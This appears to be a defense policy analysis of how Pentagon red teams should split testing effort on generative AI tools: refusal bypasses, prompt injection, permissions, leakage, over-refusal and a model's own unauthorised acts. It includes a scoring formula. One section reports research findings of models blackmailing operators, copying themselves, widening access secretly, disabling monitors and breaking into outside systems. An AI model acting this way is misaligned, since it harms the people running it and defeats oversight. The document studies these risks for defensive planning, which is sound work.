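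The Department already knew that skilled testers could get past refusals. In the fall of 2023, Alvaro Velasquez, a program manager at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), told a symposium that language models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend". *AI Easier to Exploit Than Expected, Defense Officials Say; Kathleen Hicks Quoted* (Jones, 2024) reports that work he had funded completely bypassed ChatGPT's guardrails and got it to explain how to make a bomb.

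That was three years and many models ago, but in 2026 Amazon's researchers needed only days to get around the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The Department would learn very little from another demonstration that a bypass exists. Planners need to know how long a bypass takes an ordinary user and what he gets from it, which neither demonstration was designed to measure.

### Test guidance and what Congress has ordered

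The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machine learning in general and leaves the problems specific to generative AI to later releases. It does warn that small changes in a model's input can change its output, and that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test. Both warnings apply strongly to refusals, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

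Other guidance leaves most choices to whoever runs the tool. The Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) offers best practices for AI cybersecurity and lets each part of the Department meet the underlying requirements in its own way. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a generative AI toolkit that helps put an earlier memo on managing risks into practice. That same month, Task Force Lima, the Department's study group on generative AI, recommended embedding test teams in pilot projects (CDAO, 2024).

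Congress has been more specific. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, ordered the Department to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI that addresses prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, tampering with models and several other threats (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy was due in mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress on the Department's current practices was due by August 31. The Department does not appear to have published either, although the law only required it to send the report to two committees.

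Lawmakers also ordered actual assessments, on a slower schedule. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team under CDAO's chief to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the Department to apply it to every major AI system by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the Department's business, and would cause serious harm if someone compromised it. GenAI.mil almost certainly qualifies, but it will have been open for just over two years by January 2028.

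The same law protects some of the people who might do this work. The Secretary may not eliminate certain red teams that support operational tests without certifying the decision to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Another section directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the following year's act includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If the program survives, it would give planners a record of what has gone wrong, which they badly lack.

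The Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release and set up a board that can waive testing requirements, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The board can't waive requirements that Congress has written into law, but the framework for assessing models isn't due until June 2027, so the Department may adopt several new models before the framework exists. The essay argues that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified.

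The strategy also changed the Department's definition of responsible AI, which now means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the office that audits agencies for Congress. Lawfare suggests that the assessment framework might therefore focus less on safety than the law's text implies, but notes that Congress and the Pentagon agree on cybersecurity. If that's right, tests for injection and data leakage will be easier to fund than tests of refusals.

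CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which Johnson headed when he led the medical pilot, was also short of staff in February 2026, with three of its ten positions filled, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to hire while the office was restructuring. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

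The Department does not appear to have published any test results for GenAI.mil. Vincent reported that, according to the Department's releases, each new model had cleared impact level 5, but that level concerns how the cloud environment protects data, not how the model responds to hostile text. When the platform opened, the office responsible for it did not answer detailed questions from DefenseScoop by the outlet's deadline. The Department may well test the platform thoroughly and keep the results private, which would be reasonable for any weakness it has not fixed.

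In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to build a "harness", software that runs the same tests on any supplier's model. The harness had to support automated red-teaming with adversarial prompts (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). The project, named Mystic Depot, also called for benchmarks covering unclassified, secret and top-secret work (ExecutiveGov, *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*).

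A harness suits refusal-bypass testing because it can send the same thousand prompts to each new model overnight. It is less suited to finding permission errors, which depend on how each headquarters set up its folders. If the Department buys the harness and doesn't plan the other tests, it will probably learn most about refusal bypasses, which matter least on a tool with vetted users.

### How the public catalogs treat jailbreaks

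Planners without detailed Department guidance can use public catalogs of attacks on AI, but these catalogs differ on whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, puts prompt injection first in its list of ten leading risks for language-model applications and treats jailbreaking as one form of it. ATLAS, a database of attack techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE, lists the two separately. It divides injection into direct, where the attacker types the text, and indirect, where the text arrives in something the model reads. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly separates attacks by a user who prompts the model directly from attacks by a third party who plants text. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to breach privacy, corrupt results, disrupt the service or misuse the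 model.

The difference matters when the Department hires a contractor to test a tool. A contractor who types jailbreaks into the chat window for two weeks can truthfully report, in OWASP's terms, that it tested for prompt injection, without having planted any hostile documents. The contract should therefore specify who supplies the hostile text. Section 1512 lists prompt injection and jailbreaks separately, so testing for one does not satisfy it for the other.

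The catalogs don't show how common an attack will be on a particular tool. OWASP's ranking reflects applications in general, including public ones where anyone can type anything. None of the three accounts for the users' clearances or for whether the tool's owner could fix the problems testers find. The catalogs barely cover mistaken refusals of honest users, because no attacker causes them.

### The case for testing other things

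One argument for shifting effort away from refusals is that the users are vetted. A tester who gets past a refusal has usually found something these users could do but probably won't. Poisoned documents are a threat even when users are loyal, because any outsider could plant one. When GenAI.mil opened, experts quoted in TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* warned that such injection attacks could help spies if accounts or workstations were compromised.

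Another reason is that the Department can repair only some weaknesses. The supplier trains the model's refusals, so the Department can complain about a bad one or put a filter in front of it, but it can't retrain Gemini. Feffer, VanHoudnos and colleagues, who want existing cyber red teams to take on AI systems, point out that these systems often contain "unpatchable bugs". By contrast, an administrator can correct a folder's permissions in an afternoon, and the correction will still hold when a new model arrives.

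Permission tests are also simple. A tester logs in as a supply clerk, an intelligence analyst and a partner nation's officer in turn, asks about facts that appear only in documents that user may not see, and checks the answers. The tester needs patience and a good knowledge of who should see what, but no skill at writing jailbreaks. In a report on military uses of generative AI, the Wharton School's Mack Institute says defense officials need to decide carefully when it is useful to set limits through a model's preferences and when such limits are too weak to protect sensitive information. Permission tests show whether a tool depends on such limits.

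Leakage between users needs its own tests because it can happen even if every permission is correct. An assistant that keeps notes can carry a fact from one person's session into another's. Custom agents can also leak information. Someone who builds an agent for his office may attach a spreadsheet of names, then share the agent with people who were never supposed to have the spreadsheet but could get its contents by asking. A tester can put a unique invented fact into one account, or into the files of a shared agent, and try to retrieve it from other accounts.

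Over-refusal is the easiest of these to measure, since the tool's users can supply a few hundred legitimate requests from their work, and software can run them against each new version. The medical pilot showed that the Department can recruit such users in large numbers.

### When nobody attacks and the model misbehaves

In all the attacks described so far, a person supplies hostile text. A model may also do something its organisation forbids without being asked, and Pistillo and colleagues argue in their June 2026 memorandum that the government should therefore treat models as possible insider threats. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

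They argue that models now have authorised access to classified networks and sensitive files, as human insiders do. In research settings, models have leaked information to outsiders, blackmailed the people running them, sabotaged work, and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some have tried to widen their own access secretly or to disable the software that monitored them. But the rules on insider threats mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programs that watch employees may not cover models at all.

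The researchers acknowledge that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use. Still, the danger extends beyond the laboratory. Anthropic's assessment of four incidents describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems, though the intrusions began during tests.

The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A model can't lose a career or go to prison, so deterrence doesn't work on it. Vetting doesn't work in the usual sense either, because a model has no past employers to interview. But testers can put the same model through the same situation ten thousand times, which they can't do with a person. A single model also serves thousands of people at once, so one bad tendency can show up in many offices on the same day.

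The researchers recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and limiting what they can do if testing and monitoring fail. Apollo Research would presumably benefit from more testing, but the advice is sound even if misaligned behaviour is very rare. The same measures also catch ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding a request and deleting the wrong folder, which does as much damage as deleting it deliberately.

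Refusal-bypass testing doesn't find this kind of failure. Suppose an officer asks an agent to collect the latest fuel reports, and the agent can't open one folder but finds another account's password in a script. The officer's request is proper, so the model has no reason to refuse it. To see whether the agent would use the password, a tester sets up a copy of the working environment with a harmless temptation in it, gives the agent an ordinary job, and watches what it does. The log has to record the agent's actions separately from the officer's, or investigators will blame her for what the agent did.

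Attackers may also be able to cause such behaviour. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) warns that someone who induces misalignment in a model used for national security could cause a loss of control over it. An attacker might do this with a poisoned document, so the same copied environment can be used for both tests.

### Refusals that have to hold against everyone

Some requests are wrong whatever clearance the user holds, such as asking a chatbot for help making a nerve agent for their own purposes or attacking American hospitals' computers. Very few vetted users will want such help, but even one success could do enormous damage, and a stolen login gives an unvetted person access to the same model.

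In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation and called the weaponization of models concerning (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). That is compatible with the Department's demand for models without usage limits, because it wants suppliers to block hostile users without restricting its own use.

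If suppliers are responsible for these refusals, the Department could leave most of the testing to them. OpenAI, Google and others already test their public models for help with weapons, and they have far more testers than the Responsible AI Division. But Google and xAI reportedly removed some restrictions from the models they supply to the Department, and test results for one version don't necessarily apply to another. The Department should at least confirm that its own copy still has the most serious refusals. This takes days, because the tester checks a short list and doesn't search for every possible bypass.

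Refusals also matter when a model can act, because a refusal may be the last check after it accepts a planted instruction, as in the Amazon Q case. This is a strong reason to test refusals on agents by placing the hostile text in a document. The results belong with those of the poisoned-input tests, so a planner who cuts the budget for typed jailbreaks doesn't lose them.

### Dividing 100 tester-days

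Suppose a red team has 100 person-days to divide between two tools. One is an unclassified chatbot with a very large number of users. It can answer questions about text that people paste in, but it can't search files or the web or take any action. The other runs on a secret network, answers questions from a store of reports, and saves its summaries to shared folders. Officers of a partner nation also use it, and the software filters the reports by the user's nationality before the model receives any.

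The planner scores each path to harm from 1 to 5 on three questions. Likelihood, *L*, is how probable it is that the problem will occur in a year. Damage, *D*, is how bad it would be. Fixability, *F*, is how much the Department could do about a finding. The days for each path are then

days = 100 × (*L* × *D* × *F*) / (sum of *L* × *D* × *F* over all paths)

Every score in the following table is an assumption. The products add up to 200, so each path gets half its product in days.

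| Tool | What testers look for | *L* | *D* | *F* | Product | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified tool | Wrong permissions or labels | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 | 30 |
| Classified tool | Poisoned input | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| Classified tool | Leakage between users | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 15 |
| Classified tool | Over-refusal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Classified tool | The model's own unauthorised acts | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
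| Classified tool | Refusal bypass | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Chatbot | Over-refusal | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Chatbot | Refusal bypass | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Chatbot | Leakage between users | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Chatbot | Poisoned input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The classified tool gets 80 of the 100 days. Wrong labels get the most because officials routinely make labeling mistakes, these expose real secrets, and someone can correct each one. Poisoned input is just as likely and harmful, since analysts every day feed the tool text written by adversaries, but it gets fewer days because developers have no complete cure for it. Refusal bypass scores 1 for likelihood because the software has already removed whatever a partner's officer may not see, and the other users are cleared and monitored.

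Refusal bypass is more likely on the chatbot because its user base is large and includes people with no clearance, but it mostly yields text that a determined person could find elsewhere. The chatbot has no files to expose and can't act, so its test plan omits permissions and unauthorised acts. Refusal bypass gets ten days of testing across both tools.

The testing order for the classified tool is fairly robust. If the planner changes any one of the tool's scores by one point, permissions still come first, and refusal bypass at best ties with another path.

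The chatbot's priorities change if the damage score for refusal bypass rises by just one point, from 2 to 3. Its product is then 18, above over-refusal, which makes it the top priority. A planner might raise the score if a new model were much better at writing cyberattacks. With a damage score of 5, the product is 30 and refusal bypass gets about 14 days.

Fixability is the most debatable of the three scores. A commander may most need to hear about a weakness that can't be fixed, since he can still restrict the tool or decline to use it. No path scores below 2 for fixability because the Department can always switch something off. If the planner leaves out fixability (*F*), refusal bypass gets about 14 days across the two tools instead of ten, and poisoned input ties with wrong permissions.

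One assumption does reverse the order, which is that the software filters reports before the model receives them. Suppose instead that the tool has the weaker of the two designs in the harbour example, where only the model's refusal protects the restricted reports. Officers of the partner nation have an obvious motive to get past it, so likelihood rises from 1 to 5. Damage rises to 5, because the reports may identify an informant. Fixability also rises to 5, because the Department can move the filter. The product is 125, the total becomes 317, and refusal bypass on the classified tool goes from last place to first:

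100 × 125 / 317 ≈ 39 days

The red team shouldn't spend 39 days on this, because an engineer can find out in an hour which design the tool uses by reading its design documents or asking the contractor. If it is the weaker design, the red team already has its most important finding and should wait for the repair before testing anything else. When the filter is in the right place, the first table applies again. The formula also assumes that every day spent on a path is equally productive, but testers usually find the most in the first few days.

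When a supplier releases a new model, testers need to repeat the 51 days of work on the model's own behaviour. The 49 days spent on permissions and leakage remain largely valid, because those depend mainly on the surrounding software. Five testers can repeat the 51 days of work in a little over two working weeks, within the 30 days the Department's strategy allows. Three testers would need 17 working days, and a second new model in the same month would put them past the deadline.
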